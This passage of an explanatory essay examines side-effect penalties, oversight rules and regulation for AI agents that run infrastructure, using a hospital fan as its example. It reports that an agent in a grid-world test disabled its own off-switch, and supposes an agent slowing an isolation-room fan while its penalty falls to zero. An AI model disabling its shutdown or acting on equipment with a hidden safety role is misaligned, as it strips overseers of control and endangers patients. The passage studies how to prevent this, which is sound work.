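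Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five tiny grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. Nobody told the agent that the crate mattered, but as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to make it take the longer way round. However, the version that learned without a model of its world failed another test by disabling its own off-switch. It compared only the immediate results of acting and doing nothing, and the shutdown would have come a step later.

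*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. With a single, automatically generated auxiliary goal, the AUP agent earned 98 percent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused just over half as many side effects. In one task, though, AUP removed only a quarter of the side effects, and in another it removed more than a third but earned less reward. When λ, the weight on the side-effect penalty, was set high enough, the agent stopped moving.

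#### What the penalty does for fan 12

AUP would do little to protect the isolation room, because the agent can speed the fan up again at any time. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a point for every five-minute step in which fan 12 runs at full speed, and each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before, as in the 2019 experiments. If the agent does nothing, it can collect 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If it slows the fan now, it can still return it to full speed at the next step and collect 249.

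The scaled penalty is 1 ÷ 250 = 0.004. With the λ of 0.67 from the same experiments, the agent loses about 0.003 points of reward for slowing the fan, whereas it would lose 0.67 for wrecking it. Once the fan is slow, leaving it slow counts as doing nothing, so the penalty falls to zero while infectious air flows into the corridor. Turner and colleagues note that the formula only lightly penalises actions that are easy to reverse. Speeding the fan up again doesn't undo an infection, and the agent has no data on infections.

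A designer who knew enough to add an auxiliary goal about the room's pressure could also write a limit.

#### Where the method stands now

AUP remains a research method. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) concludes that such measures apply only to fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they need states that the agent can observe. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three further problems with AUP: it requires computing the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and it guarantees nothing about how often harm will happen.

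Their replacement scores each action with a panel of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and penalises actions that the panel rates very differently from a safe default. It also adjusts λ after every step:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm recorded at step *t*, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the operator will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of recorded harm settles at or below α if the agent always falls back on the safe default when it is cautious enough.

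The rule could make things worse when a resource has a hidden safety function. Every step without recorded harm lowers λ by ηα. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, λ falls from 1 to 0 in 200 steps, which takes less than 17 hours at one step every five minutes. If nobody measures the leak, the agent becomes less cautious while the leak continues. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reliable records of harm may be sparse in practice, and that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

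*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an extension of AUP as one of five separate objectives, weighted so that the four safety objectives always outweigh the task. In a hospital, this would stop a large energy saving from outweighing the penalty, but it wouldn't help if the penalty for slowing fan 12 were already close to zero.

### What authorities advise and require

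#### The joint guidance of December 2025

In December 2025 the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Their co-authors include the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance has no legal force.

The agencies warn that AI may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that it can produce plausible but false information. They conclude that systems like large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This is sound advice, but it helps only with known safety functions. It wouldn't stop an agent from slowing fan 12, because as far as anyone in the hospital can tell, that is a decision about energy.

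Their general advice on control is more useful here. They want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also want operators to set thresholds at which control returns to ordinary automation or to people, and to log the AI's actions under its own identity.

An agent that sends a command every five minutes sends 288 a day, and nobody will examine that many properly. A list of cleared resources makes the advice practical, because the agent can act alone on those and has to ask only about the rest. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, "bounded deployment", which combines narrow permissions with human approval and a way to undo changes.

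#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, on "high-risk" systems. According to *Recital 55* of the Act, these include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A hospital's own ventilation isn't on that list, so the agent in the example would probably fall outside this category. Software that chooses which circuits a utility cuts is a much closer fit.

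The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and changed the definition of a safety component. There are now two ways for a component to qualify:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

AI that does only non-safety work, such as optimising performance, doesn't qualify. But a further clause covers any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

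That clause matters most for an infrastructure agent, but it has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to know about the danger to apply it. Second, an agent that slows the wrong fan because the fan seems wasteful hasn't obviously failed or malfunctioned, since it did what its makers designed it to do. A court might read "malfunction" more broadly, but until one does, a supplier has good reason to call its product an optimiser.

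The European Commission's draft examples in *Critical Infrastructure* class software that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk. They exclude software that optimises an electricity grid by forecasting demand, because "the core safety functions are handled separately". In Texas, nobody had handled the gas supply separately. Some of the examples are hard to tell apart. Software that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, but not if it only enriches a human operator's decisions. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, reads the draft as excluding functions aimed at optimisation. The Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and that it may update them.

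The duties for safety components in critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027, instead of the originally planned 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private operator who installs an agent in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for many years without these duties.

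#### Standards for AI in functional safety

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a boiler's fuel cut-off. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. The standards they recommend, from the European body ETSI, cover cyber security.

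In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It discusses both AI that performs a safety function and ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. Technical reports don't set requirements, but ISO and IEC have begun work on a specification that would, ISO/IEC TS 22440. In the EU, the amended AI Act requires the Commission to request standards that would let a company meet the Act and existing product-safety law together. For now, guarding an AI-controlled fan with an ordinary pressure trip is much easier to justify than replacing the trip with AI.

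### Objections to permitted lists

#### They waste capacity

Much of what the agent may not touch is in fact unneeded, and the hospital still pays to power it. In a regional shortage, this unnecessary use may also leave other people without electricity.

The waste shrinks as staff clear more resources. The hospital's list gets 24 kW from office fans that draw 50 kW. If staff could show that other fans drawing 131 kW can safely move a fifth less air, the list would gain 64 kW and reach the full 150 kW. Those fans are less than half of the ventilation, and they need not include the isolation room's. The agent can rank the uncleared resources by how much power they would save, so that staff know what to investigate next.

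#### They go out of date

When somebody installs a new fan, a permitted list is safer than a protected list because the agent can't touch the fan until someone adds it. Neither list helps when equipment already cleared for the agent takes on a safety role, as when the hospital turns a storeroom into an isolation room. If 2 percent of 50 permitted entries take on a safety role each year, that is one entry a year, and with an annual review it stays on the list for about six months on average.

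Every entry should therefore have an expiry date, after which the agent loses the resource unless somebody clears it again. Staff should also repeat the check when a room or program changes use, as they would repeat a hazard analysis. Busy staff will let some entries lapse, but the hospital then loses only what the agent would have saved by managing those resources.

#### People end up approving everything

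The most serious objection is that pressure to approve resources could make the permitted list grow until it covers the same 1,100 kW as before, with every entry signed off. Refusing to approve a resource raises the next electricity bill, while a wrong approval may have no visible effect for years. Data-centre operators who can label more of their load as flexible may also get a faster grid connection.

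Limiting an agent's permissions at the start is easier than taking them back later. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, that operators and governments should build resilience into AI-run infrastructure now, before changing course becomes too costly. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse a decision. A hospital that has let its agent manage all the fans for five years may no longer employ anyone who knows how to balance them by hand.

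The person who clears a resource shouldn't be responsible for the energy budget, and should have to record the evidence for each approval. The hospital can also test its reviewers by slipping in requests they should refuse, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. If a reviewer approves three of ten such requests, the hospital should suspend that person's recent approvals until someone else checks them.
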